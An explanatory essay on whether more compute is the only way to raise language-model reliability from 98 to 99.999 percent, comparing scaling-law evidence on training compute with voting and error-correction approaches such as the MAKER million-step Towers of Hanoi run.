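# Is scaling compute the only route from high to very high reliability in language models?

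## What going from 98 to 99.999 percent means

A large language model writes one fragment of text at a time, guessing what should come next based on patterns learned from an enormous body of writing. The guesses are often excellent, but the procedure doesn't guarantee a correct answer, so developers report reliability as the percentage of answers that are right. On some tests that percentage has reached 100. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, point out that GPT-5.2 Thinking and Gemini 3 Pro have perfect scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for strong school students. But an exam with a few dozen questions cannot show whether a model errs once in a thousand answers or once in a hundred thousand. People disagree about whether more computing power is the only way to get from ordinary to very high reliability.

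Going from 98 to 99.999 percent means cutting the error rate (the share of answers that are wrong) by a factor of 2,000, from 1 in 50 to 1 in 100,000. Over a million requests, failures would fall from 20,000 to 10. Engineers count such improvements in nines, where each nine is a tenfold cut in the error rate, so 99.9 percent is three nines and 99.999 percent is five. A model at 98 percent has 1.7 nines, so reaching five takes another 3.3. A website that fails 2 percent of the time is down for about a week each year, while one with five nines is down for about five minutes.

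### What the percentage counts

People use the word "reliability" for at least three different things, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

These percentages usually mean accuracy over many inputs. Kim and colleagues define it by the probability of a wrong answer to a question drawn at random from a fixed set. The result depends on the set as well as the model, so a model could be near perfect on one set and poor on another. Their sets contain about 100,000 variants of a single school word problem, with the names and quantities swapped. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, accordingly recommends tying any reported failure rate to a written, versioned description of the measurement method.

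Reliability can also mean getting the same result from the same input. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so two runs of the same question may produce different results. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, run each task several times, take the share of successes p, and average (2p − 1)² over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly, so a model that fails a task every time is perfectly consistent on it. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a set of stress tests, uses a stricter definition, under which the repeated runs must agree on the correct outcome. It measures pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed.

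Suppose two models both score 98 percent on a list of 100 questions. Model A always fails the same two questions and no others, while Model B has a 2 percent chance of failing each question. If we ask every question ten times and count only those answered correctly every time, A still scores 98 percent, but B drops to about 82 percent. Under Rabanser and colleagues' formula, A scores a perfect 1 and B scores 0.92. The models also need different fixes, because asking each question several times and taking the most common answer would correct B's errors but not A's.

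### Errors over a long task

The remaining sense of reliability is success over a chain of steps. It matters most for agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a browser or a command line and may take hundreds of steps to finish a job. If an agent does each step correctly with probability p, steps fail independently, and one failure ruins the job, then a job of n steps succeeds with probability p to the power n.

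| Success per step | Errors | Nines | Success over 100 steps | Steps at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1 in 50 | 1.7 | 13% | 34 |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 2 | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 99.0% | 6,931 |
| 99.999% | 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 99.9% | 69,314 |

The last column comes from rearranging the formula, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) do in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. The longest chain that a model completes with probability s has ln(s)/ln(p) steps. When p is close to 1, halving the error rate doubles the length of that chain. An improvement from 99.9 to 99.95 percent would barely register on a short test, and Sinha and colleagues conclude that short tests can make progress falsely appear to stall.

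Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same arithmetic to time. He took results from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks agents can complete, in human working time, and found that a constant chance of failure per minute fitted the results about as well as METR's own curve. Under this model, an agent has a half-life, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, and at the high end each further nine of reliability divides the achievable length by ten. An agent with a half-life of ten hours would succeed 98 percent of the time on tasks of about 17 minutes, and 99.999 percent of the time on tasks of about half a second.

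Nobody has measured anything close to that half-second. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) reports that the task length at 80 percent success is four to six times shorter than at 50 percent, whereas Ord's model predicts about three times. It also reports that there were too few tasks to measure the length with confidence even at 95 percent.

The simple formula depends on steps being independent and p being constant, which is only roughly true. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common words with numbers, named one word per turn, and asked for the running total. Almost every model was near perfect on the first turn. But Qwen3-32B, the best of those that answered without reasoning first, fell below 50 percent accuracy within 15 turns, which implies an average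 of no more than about 95.5 percent per turn. Part of the decline came from the models' own mistakes. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, accuracy on later turns dropped further. Models that write out their reasoning before answering did not show this effect. For the others, p falls as the task goes on, so the formula overestimates their reliability.

Multiplying out p to the power n can also underestimate reliability, because agents sometimes notice an error and recover. In 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate after newer fits suggested that the rate falls over the course of a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, then showed that such fits cannot establish whether it does. Some tasks are easier per minute than others. If each task has its own constant failure rate, the easier ones make up a growing share of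 the successes as tasks get longer, and the average curve bends exactly as it would if the rate fell within each task. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. Zhao's reanalysis of METR's repeated runs counts against a constant or falling rate for five frontier models in an older release of the data, but in the newer release the result depends on how METR obtained its human times, and the whole analysis rests on assumptions that cannot be checked against the data. It is therefore unclear whether p to the power n should be corrected up or down, and it is best treated as a baseline.

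### Two kinds of compute, one supply of hardware

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations a computer carries out. Developers use training compute to produce a model, first in pretraining, where the model learns to predict text, and then in reinforcement learning, where it attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Inference compute is what a finished model uses each time it answers. An operator can increase it by letting the model write a longer chain of reasoning or by asking it the same question many times.

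Training and inference can run on the same chips, so a claim that reliability needs "more hardware" leaves open whether the extra compute goes to training or inference. This greatly affects the cost. A developer pays for a thousandfold increase in training compute once and can spread that expense over every later user, but pays for a thousandfold increase in inference compute with every question.

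### The march of nines

The best-known claim about how much work each extra nine of reliability takes comes from self-driving cars. Andrej Karpathy led Tesla's work on them from 2017 to 2022. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him in October 2025 why the technology had taken so long, Karpathy called it "a march of nines" and said, "Every single nine is the same amount of work." A demonstration that works 90 percent of the time has only the first nine. Karpathy recalled that the team got through perhaps two or three nines in his five years at Tesla, with more still to go.

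If each nine takes the same amount of effort, errors fall exponentially with effort, and the 3.3 nines between 98 and 99.999 percent take 3.3 times the effort of one. The alternative is a power law, in which the error rate is proportional to compute raised to the power −a. Each nine then multiplies the compute needed by the same factor, which requires far more compute overall. Going from 98 to 99.999 percent would take 2,000 times the compute if a is 1, and 4 million times if a is one half.

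According to *The March of Nines*, an essay on the technology blog The Technium, the phrase was common among silicon wafer makers and web hosting companies long before Karpathy used it. Workplace folklore holds that each nine takes either as much effort as the last or, in another version, ten times as much. The second version amounts to a power law with an exponent *a* of about 1. In both versions, on this account, reaching the next nine requires new kinds of redundancy and monitoring, or a different organisation of the work, rather than more of the same. If language models behave like wafers and web servers in this respect, scaling up alone will not get them to the next nine.

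It is hard to tell from years of experience whether each nine takes a constant amount of work or a constant multiple of the previous amount, though. If a team's resources grow exponentially, a constant multiple also takes a constant time. For example, Ord combined his constant failure rate with the doubling of achievable task length every seven months, which METR had measured by early 2025, and got about two years for each additional nine. That is close to the pace Karpathy remembered from Tesla, and it is equally compatible with steady work and with exponentially growing budgets.

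Karpathy was also speaking from memory about cars, not reporting a measurement of language models. The work he described was fixing one set of failures after another as they appeared in real-world use. He extended the lesson to production software, where a single mistake can leak the personal data of millions. Patel objected that language models already have the general perception and common sense that self-driving teams spent years building, so a new use might resemble taking a working car to a new city. Karpathy was not fully persuaded. He agreed that a general model differs from a system built for one purpose, but thought the models were still fallible and full of gaps. Others have used the phrase less cautiously. In a guest post on VentureBeat, the engineer Nikhil Mungel applies it to multi-step business workflows, with a table of how errors compound but no data on how much work each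 nine takes there.

### What "only route" could mean

Someone who says compute is the only route to 99.999 percent reliability may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

The claim may be that cutting errors from 1 in 50 to 1 in 100,000 necessarily takes far more compute than the 98 percent model used. A single counterexample would disprove this, such as a better training recipe or an automatic check that achieved the same cut with the same amount of compute. Rabanser and colleagues hold that reliability is separate from raw capability and that a less capable system can be highly reliable within its limits. A pocket calculator is the extreme case, though it hardly shows that a general-purpose model could be as reliable.

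A stronger claim is that compute is sufficient, so that applying more of it to existing methods would achieve very high reliability. This fails if some errors persist no matter how much compute is used. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra asks the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan to imagine an agent that is reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding, but slow and expensive because it triple-checks everything. Narayanan replies that such an agent would be very convincing evidence, since he does not expect cost to stay a barrier for long. But he had seen nothing to suggest that more compute could produce one without innovations. This is a claim about the methods of the time, and is weaker than saying that compute could never be enough.

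The claim may instead be that compute is the bottleneck, meaning that more compute would help more than an increase in anything else in short supply. This can be false even if compute is necessary, because a laboratory may have the chips but lack a good way to use them. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic described something like this in a 2025 interview, Patel's *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, when Patel asked why laboratories spent so little compute on reinforcement learning compared with pretraining. Douglas answered that it is better to get the algorithm right before scaling up, much as it can be better to delay a space mission until a faster ship exists. He also no longer thought that missing nines of reliability kept agents from doing a full day's work, and blamed missing context and loosely defined tasks instead. His colleague Trenton Bricken, in the same conversation, still thought the obstacle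 was reliability.

There are three main positions on how to get from 98 to 99.999 percent reliability. Advocates of training compute expect errors to keep falling predictably as training runs grow, and regard everything else as secondary. Advocates of voting and error correction argue that a system can use more inference compute to combine or check many fallible answers until very few mistakes remain. Advocates of better training methods argue that which errors remain depends mostly on what a model practises and what it is rewarded for.

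## The case for training compute, and the dispute over its price

The argument for training compute begins with a regularity in pretraining loss that researchers have been checking since about 2020. In pretraining, a model reads part of a passage and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that followed, averaged over many tokens. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one gives zero. Pretraining adjusts the model to lower this average.

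Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2020 that loss falls as a power of training compute, L = (C₀/C)^a, where C is the compute, C₀ is a constant and a is the scaling exponent, which they estimated at about 0.05. This relationship is a straight line on logarithmic axes, so a laboratory can fit the line to a series of small training runs and extend it to predict the loss of a larger one.

The loss can't fall forever, because text is partly unpredictable. After "she ordered a glass of", several words are reasonable, and even a perfect model would have to divide its probability among them. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a law for the loss that includes a constant, which remains however large the model and its data become. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) gives the usual form for a model with N parameters (the adjustable values inside it)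 as L ≈ (N_c/N)^α + L∞, where L∞ is the irreducible loss. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it at 1.69 for their text. Their formula gives a loss of about 1.94 for Chinchilla, the model they built to test their conclusions, so only about an eighth of Chinchilla's loss could still be removed.

Forecasts from such laws have become very accurate, and few other ways of improving a model come with forecasts as good. *Skaling* (2026) fitted several versions on low-compute runs and used them to predict the loss of 112 higher-compute runs. The best version missed by 0.6 percent on average, about a quarter of the error of the form that Hoffmann and colleagues had used. *Predict before you train* (2026) applied the same kind of law to models of particle collisions and predicted the loss of five held-out models to within 1 percent, at up to 113 times the largest compute used for the fit. Coveney and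 Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, think that scaling is hopeless as a route to scientific reliability, but even they accept that the trend in language models shows no break over nearly six orders of magnitude.

### Every task at once, including the rare ones

Training compute also improves many abilities at once. A fix for date arithmetic does not improve answers about contract law, whereas a lower loss reflects better prediction across all the training text. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) ran 130 training experiments at Apple and tested the models on twelve benchmarks, from science questions to Python programming. Accuracy rose smoothly with compute on all twelve, without anyone having to choose which weakness to fix first.

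However, more compute helps with a task only if the training data cover it. In a repeat of the exercise with C4, a collection of ordinary web text, the models did no better than chance on mathematics and code at budgets of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations.

The argument from breadth matters most for rare cases. A model that is right 98 percent of the time presumably handles the common cases already, leaving a long list of unusual ones that no developer could write down in advance. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* suggests that natural data may itself have a power-law structure, and that scaling laws arise because networks learn it. As a simplified illustration, suppose that questions come in kinds, and that the kth most common kind appears with a frequency proportional to k^−(1+b). A model that has mastered the n most common kinds fails only on the rest, which make up a share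 of questions roughly proportional to n^−b. Its error rate therefore keeps falling as it learns more kinds, without anyone having to list them.

The same arithmetic explains why each additional nine of reliability might take more compute. If b is 1, a model must master 2,000 times as many kinds of question to cut its errors 2,000-fold. Each new kind is rarer than the last, so the model needs more text to encounter it.

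Some evidence also suggests that larger models are less uncertain, but this only weakly supports the case, because a model can be certain and wrong. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, compared 21 methods of estimating a model's uncertainty. In the model families whose internals they could inspect, larger models had lower estimated uncertainty by every method, and they propose this as a separate scaling law.

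### What a 2,000-fold cut would cost

If errors follow a power law too, cutting them by a factor F takes F^(1/a) times the compute. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates that the compute used for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, and the last column of the table uses that rate.

| Scaling exponent | Compute for one nine | Compute from 98 to 99.999% | Years at fivefold growth |
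|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10²⁰ times | 10⁶⁶ times | 94 |
| 0.1 | 10¹⁰ times | 10³³ times | 47 |
| 0.5 | 100 times | 4 million times | 9 |
| 1 | 10 times | 2,000 times | 5 |

With an exponent of 0.5 or more, training compute could plausibly deliver five nines within a decade or so, though this assumes a lot, because much of the recent growth in compute has come from bigger budgets, which can't grow fivefold a year for long. With an exponent of 0.1 or less, it is not feasible. Even if chips became a million times cheaper to run, a developer in the second row's situation would still need another factor of 10²⁷.

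The compute needed depends mostly on the exponent, which can change with the model's design. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) compared a standard design with one in which the model gets bigger partway through training. The growing design had a better exponent, so its advantage widened as compute increased, and the scaling law fitted on small runs correctly predicted the loss of a run with eight times the compute. Switching to a more carefully filtered set of web pages improved task results only by a constant factor, which saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Raising the exponent from 0.05 to 0.06 would reduce the compute needed for 99.999 percent reliability from 10⁶⁶ to 10⁵⁵ times as much. Even the lower figure is absurdly large, but the difference shows how sensitive these totals are to the exponent.

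### The argument that the price is out of reach

Kaplan and colleagues published exponents of 0.05 for compute, 0.075 for parameters and 0.095 for data, which Coveney and Succi rounded up to 0.1 as a generous estimate. They compared language models with Monte Carlo simulation, a standard scientific technique that estimates a quantity by random sampling. Its error falls with the square root of the number of samples, so each nine takes 100 times the work, which scientists already find hard to tolerate. At an exponent of 0.1, each nine takes ten billion times the resources. Coveney and Succi use an exponent of 0.05 for electrical power, so each nine takes 10²⁰ times the power. They call raising language models to the standards of scientific inquiry "intractable by any reasonable measure".

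Their title is slightly misleading, because they argue that the slope is too shallow to be useful, not that progress has stopped. The exponents are still positive, and they regard the popular debate about whether scaling will hit a wall as marginal.

They also propose a likely explanation for the shallow slope, though the estimate of the compute required doesn't depend on it. They argue that a network learns by turning inputs that follow a bell curve into outputs that don't, and that such outputs tend to have fat tails, meaning extreme values are fairly common. Fat-tailed quantities take far more data to estimate accurately. In their worked example, where fluctuations can reach 100 times the typical size, matching the accuracy of a bell curve takes 10,000 times as many samples. They add that any sufficiently large body of data contains a growing number of accidental correlations, whatever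 the data are about.

The estimate depends on treating loss as if it were the error rate. Coveney and Succi concede that this is "not entirely correct". They point out that zero loss isn't the goal and that a slightly wrong guess at the next word often does no harm. But they maintain that the difference would disappear if models had to do quantitative scientific and mathematical work.

The irreducible term in the loss is a problem for that defence. By Hoffmann and colleagues' figures, a tenfold cut in Chinchilla's loss would bring it to 0.19, far below the floor of 1.69, so no amount of compute could achieve it. If loss were the error rate, no model could be ten times more accurate than Chinchilla at anything, yet current models get perfect scores on competition mathematics.

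Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.05 also comes from a curve fitted without a floor. When loss is levelling off towards a floor, the total falls more slowly, in proportion, than the part that compute can still reduce. With the floor subtracted, Hoffmann and colleagues' constants imply that this reducible loss falls with an exponent of about 0.15. One nine would then take about three million times the compute, which is more than three thousand times smaller than Coveney and Succi's lower estimate.

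Loss and error nearly coincide in one situation, when a question has a single correct answer one token long, the model samples its answer from its own probabilities, and the correct answer is likely. If the correct token has probability p, the error rate is 1 − p and the loss on that token is −ln p. At p = 0.98 these are 0.0200 and 0.0202, so a scaling law for the loss on correct answers would also be a law for errors. But the published exponents are for the average loss over all kinds of text, most of which has no bearing on whether an answer is right, and there is no particular reason for the two losses to fall at the same speed. The match also disappears if the model always outputs its most probable token. With p = 0.6 the loss is 0.51, but the model never gets the question wrong.

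van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, likewise cite several studies in which lower loss did not reliably bring better performance on tasks. Coveney and Succi's arithmetic is sound as a price for loss. To find the price of nines, someone has to measure errors.

### Fitting errors to compute directly

Several groups have done this, usually with a formula like −ln Q = A/C^a, where Q is accuracy and A is a constant. When Q is close to 1, −ln Q nearly equals the error rate, so the exponent a has the same meaning as in the table.

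Before it finished training GPT-4, OpenAI used a very similar formula to predict the model's pass rate on some of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company extrapolated from models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute, and the prediction was successful. The report gives the form of the law without the value of its exponent, and GPT-4 solved 67 percent of HumanEval, so the fit provides little evidence about the last 2 percent of errors. The report also notes that performance on an individual problem occasionally gets worse with scale. A few such problems hardly affect an average of 67 percent but could account for all the remaining errors at 99.999 percent.

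In 2024, Gadre and colleagues related error to loss rather than directly to compute. They found, as Krajewski and colleagues describe it, that the logarithm of the average error across many tasks is nearly a linear function of loss. This gives no exponent for error against compute, and their models, with at most 6.9 billion parameters, were nowhere near a 1 percent error rate. Loss has a floor, so if the line continued all the way down, the error rate would also have a floor above zero, which would weaken the case for compute.

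Krajewski and colleagues argue that predicting loss from compute, and then accuracy from loss, adds a second source of error, so they fitted accuracy directly to compute. For multiple-choice tests, they first subtracted the score a model would get by guessing. They used training runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations to predict accuracy in runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute, and their predictions were off by 2 percentage points on average. Predictions based on loss were off by more than twice as much.

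Their exponents are much larger than Coveney and Succi's. The columns in their table of coefficients appear to be mislabeled, but the reading that reproduces their measured accuracies gives exponents from about 0.13 on WebQS, a set of factual questions, to 0.37 on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. At those rates, each additional nine of reliability takes between about 500 and 50 million times the compute. Going from 98 to 99.999 percent would take between 10⁹ and 10²⁵ times the compute, or about 13 to 36 years if compute grows fivefold each year.

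The highest exponent is on mathematics, which is a problem for Coveney and Succi because they expected loss and error to converge in quantitative work. School word problems are very different from scientific computing, so this result doesn't refute them, but it does mean they can't simply assume an exponent of 0.1 or less for quantitative work.

The study gives advocates of training compute only limited support, though. Judging from the reported errors, the highest accuracy among its larger models was about 93 percent, on a science quiz called SciQ. On GSM8K it was about 58 percent. According to the fitted GSM8K curve, reaching 98 percent would take about 5,000 times the compute of the largest run, and reaching 99.999 percent would take still more. Krajewski and colleagues checked the curve over only a 6.7-fold range of compute.

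Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, fitted a similar curve with an added floor. They tested Pythia, a family of eight open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on 128 problems from each of two sets, GSM8K and a harder set of competition problems. On GSM8K the exponent was about 0.12 when a model had one attempt per problem, and about 0.375 when it had 10,000 attempts and needed only one success. The second figure is relevant only to a system that can pick out a correct answer among 10,000 attempts, which is a separate problem from producing one.

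The floor in their single-attempt fit was about 2, which caps accuracy at e^−2, or 14 percent, no matter how much compute goes into training. This can't be a limit on language models in general, because Krajewski and colleagues' models had roughly four times that accuracy with a similar amount of compute. The Pythia models were too weak at one attempt per problem to show how the curve would continue. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that they could forecast the largest model's performance reliably only from models within about two orders of magnitude of its compute. The smallest compute increase in the table above is more than three orders of magnitude.

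The most recent of these studies, by van Adrichem and colleagues, shows how easily such forecasts go wrong. It used Delphi, a series of open models trained with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ operations. The largest scored 25.9 percent on GSM8K. A standard fit to models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations missed this score by 13 percentage points, and including models with up to 10²² reduced the error only to 12. The error fell below 3 points when the researchers gave the small models hints, such as part of a worked solution, and fitted accuracy jointly to compute and the amount of help. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) also describes reliable prediction of task performance as an unsolved challenge, unlike prediction of loss.

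van Adrichem and colleagues used an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of compute. Near the top, the gap between an S-curve of this kind and its upper limit shrinks as a power law too, with an exponent set by the slope in the middle. A forecast of the final nines would therefore rest entirely on how quickly models improve between, say, 20 and 80 percent, and on the assumption that nothing changes after that.

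The GSM8K results also suggest that accuracy depends on much more than compute, even in pretraining. The largest Delphi model used more than twice the compute of any model in Krajewski and colleagues' study, yet it scored less than half as well as their larger ones. The tests weren't identical, and differences in prompting may explain part of the gap. But a large part is probably due to Krajewski and colleagues' training text, a tenth of which was worked mathematics. None of these pretraining fits accounts for later reinforcement learning, which can change accuracy again.

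### Whether the curve levels off

No published fit of error to compute includes models with error rates below 1 percent, which matters because curves that agree at moderate accuracy can diverge at high accuracy. Krajewski and colleagues assume in their main formula that accuracy approaches 100 percent as compute increases. In an appendix, they estimate the limit from the data instead. The estimate is 100 percent for seven of the twelve benchmarks, but between 90 and 95 percent for three others: PIQA, which tests everyday physical knowledge; HellaSwag, which asks for the likeliest continuation of a scene; and LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage.

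The version with a limit also predicted the larger models' performance better on all three benchmarks. On PIQA its average error was 0.3 percent, compared with 1.9 percent for the version without a limit. If these limits are real, no amount of compute would bring a model to 98 percent on those benchmarks, let alone 99.999 percent.

Krajewski and colleagues attribute such limits to mislabelled or ambiguous questions, which would make them limits of the tests rather than the models. That is plausible for a limit of 95 percent, but the method can't distinguish between these two kinds of limit, and it sometimes gives implausible values. For WebQS it gave a limit of 51 percent, which they consider unlikely to be correct. Yet the fit with that limit predicted the larger models' scores with an error of 1.3 percent, compared with 7.3 percent for the fit without it. A curve can evidently be wrong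 about where accuracy levels off and still give accurate forecasts over the next sixfold increase in compute.

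## The case for voting and error correction

Voting and error correction remove most of a model's errors before anyone sees them, without changing the model. Digital communication has worked this way for decades. Cables and radio links regularly flip bits, but in 1948 Claude Shannon proved that a sender who adds enough redundancy can get a message through a noisy channel with as few errors as desired, provided the message rate stays below a limit set by the noise.

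In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues at the IT company Cognizant and UT Austin point out that error correction lets engineers treat computers as deterministic, and they argue for applying it to language models too. Some of a language model's mistakes may also be a kind of noise. The simplest code for a noisy channel repeats each bit several times, and the equivalent for a model is to ask it the same question several times and compare the answers. The analogy is loose, and *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), which applies the mathematics of error-correcting codes to groups of agents, classes such voting as redundancy through random sampling, unlike the exact logical checks in its own theory.

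### Sampling until one answer leads by k votes

Meyerson and colleagues keep asking the same question, in a fresh session each time, until one answer has k more votes than any other. Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability p and there is only one wrong answer, with probability 1 − p. A vote that the right answer wins contains some number n of wrong votes and n + k right ones, so any particular sequence of this kind has probability p^(n+k) × (1 − p)^n. Swapping every right vote for a wrong one, and the reverse, produces a sequence that the wrong answer wins, with probability p^n × (1 − p)^(n+k). Whatever n is, the original is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. Every winning sequence has exactly one such image, so the right answer wins with probability

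p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

If a model is right 98 percent of the time, the odds of a right answer are 49 to 1 on a single try, and requiring a lead of k votes raises them to 49^k to 1. Each vote moves the lead towards the right answer by 2p − 1 on average, where p is the probability that a single vote is right, so a decision takes roughly k/(2p − 1) samples.

| Lead required | Error rate | Average samples |
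|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1 |
| 2 | 0.04% | 2.1 |
| 3 | 0.00085% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 0.000017% | 4.2 |

Requiring a lead of three votes therefore raises a model's reliability from 98 percent to over 99.999 percent with about 3.1 times the inference compute, if its errors are independent across samples. Achieving the same through pretraining would take between 10⁹ and 10²⁵ times the compute, according to the exponents that Krajewski and colleagues fitted, although the model would only have to be trained once. Voting also fits Karpathy's description of every nine taking the same amount of work. Each vote added to the required lead divides the error rate by 49, so another nine takes about 0.6 of a sample more.

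The rule needs few samples because it stops early. At 98 percent accuracy per sample, the first three samples are all correct 94 percent of the time, and the vote ends there. A simple majority of five samples would leave an error rate of 0.008 percent, and passing five nines would take seven. Meyerson and colleagues took the rule from the sequential probability ratio test, a statistical procedure that minimises the average number of samples needed for a given error rate.

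Assuming that all wrong votes go to the same answer is pessimistic. If a model's mistakes differ, they split the wrong votes and the right answer wins more often. No simple formula covers the general case, so Meyerson and colleagues use the worst case.

### Splitting a long task into single steps

The probability of completing a task of s steps without an error is the formula above raised to the power s. For a million steps at 98 percent accuracy each, a required lead of three votes gives about a 0.01 percent chance of success, a lead of four gives 83 percent, and a lead of five gives 99.6 percent. Each extra vote in the required lead offsets a 49-fold increase in the number of steps, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of s. The total number of votes therefore grows as s ln s, only slightly faster than the number of steps.

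This holds only if each call handles one step. If each call handles m steps instead, the chance of getting them all right is p^m. When two replies count as the same vote only if they match exactly, the wrong replies are split among a huge number of different sequences. Meyerson and colleagues generously assume that the right sequence competes with just one rival, which differs from it by a single mistake. Even so, only a fraction p^(m−1) of the replies match either sequence, and the rest are wasted. The compute needed therefore grows by a factor of 1/p^(m−1), which is exponential in m. At 98 percent accuracy per step, the whole job takes about 7 times as much compute with 100 steps per call and 24,000 times as much with 500. With 1,000 steps per call, the model almost never writes the same sequence twice, and the factor is 580 million.

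Splitting a task can also make each step more accurate. Sinha and colleagues found that models without written reasoning do worse once their own mistakes are in the record, and a fresh call starts without that record. But it also has only the information the previous call passed on. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, had the open model gpt-oss-20b reconcile a ledger one transaction at a time. They measured how quickly a single agent's accuracy fell as its context filled up, and how much accuracy was lost at each handover to a new agent. From these measurements they predicted that a chain of agents with five steps each would beat a single agent on ledgers of more than about 10 steps. The chain did win at 20, 50 and 100 steps, and its success rate was within 9 percentage points of the prediction each time. They ran nothing shorter than 20 steps, so they did not test the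 predicted crossover point.

Their model also helps explain why researchers disagree about multi-agent systems. Some have proved that a single agent with the same information and budget must do at least as well as a group that passes messages. Anchan and Sen show that these proofs assume an agent uses a long context as accurately as a short one. If accuracy declines with length, as it did on the ledger, the proofs no longer apply. Where a task is divided evidently matters a great deal. In one comparison they cite, six automatically designed multi-agent systems nearly always lost to plain voting on whole answers, while an expert-designed decomposition raised GPT-5's score on a long-context task from 57.0 to 96.5.

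Two of the Cognizant researchers, Meyerson and Qiu (2025), had argued earlier in *Position* that designers should choose those cuts by counting the computation used in model calls instead of copying human job titles. In their example, a "tester" and a "debugger" repeatedly reread and rewrite a whole program to remove its bugs. Showing the debugger only the faulty function reduces its computation by a factor on the order of the number of bugs times the square of the number of functions. That assumes every function has a complete and correct specification, which few real programs have.

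### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson and colleagues at Cognizant tested the whole approach on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so each additional disk roughly doubles its length. Researchers at Apple had found in 2025 that leading reasoning models failed completely beyond about eight disks, or 255 moves. Meyerson's team used 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, and counted the attempt as a failure if any move was wrong.

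Their system, MAKER, makes a separate series of calls for every move. Each call contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it in place. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position. The position in the winning reply is then used in the calls for the next move.

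Before the full run, the team tested several models on a random sample of steps. Small models without written reasoning made about as few errors as more expensive reasoning models, and the error rate didn't rise with the number of disks. OpenAI's o3-mini had the lowest error rate of the proprietary models, but the team chose gpt-4.1-mini because it had by far the lowest projected cost. They calculated that an answer needed a lead of three votes at each step for a 95 percent chance of a perfect run. By their formula, a lead of three is enough only if the model gets more than about 99.63 percent of steps right, so MAKER started from a model that was already very reliable on this kind of step. A model that was 98 percent reliable would have needed a lead of five.

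MAKER also discarded suspicious replies before counting votes, namely those that ran to more than 750 tokens or broke the required format. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent for shorter ones. The format check rejected any position that did not list each of the 20 disks exactly once, so it caught some real errors as well as formatting problems. In one sample that broke both rules, the model overlooked that disk 1 was on top of disk 2. It found three legal moves where the strategy should leave only one, and repeated the same reasoning until it hit the 2,048-token limit used for that part of the analysis.

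The run finished with no errors. Most steps were settled after three votes, and the number still undecided then fell exponentially with each round, so the first three votes used nearly all the compute. A cruder rule, accepting the first answer to reach three votes, would also have produced a perfect solution from the same votes.

If the moves are treated as independent trials, zero errors in 1,048,575 moves implies, with 95 percent confidence, an error rate below about 1 in 350,000. That is comfortably better than five nines (99.999 percent reliability), and the team achieved it with a cheap model and no additional training. However, the result comes from a single run on one very uniform kind of step.

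### Mistakes that came up twice

The calculation assumes that errors are independent. Meyerson and colleagues tested this by running gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, and found none that it got wrong both times. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because at an error rate of about 1 in 1,000, each run would contain only about ten errors. If a tenth of those errors were repeatable, two runs would still show no overlap about a third of the time.

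The full run was a much larger test. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on no more than one or two of the million steps. Both were wrong on many more steps when the team counted long replies and repaired badly formatted ones instead of discarding them. Discarding those replies removed some of the excess. So few replies were affected that the average error rate hardly changed, and the main benefit was that fewer mistakes coincided.

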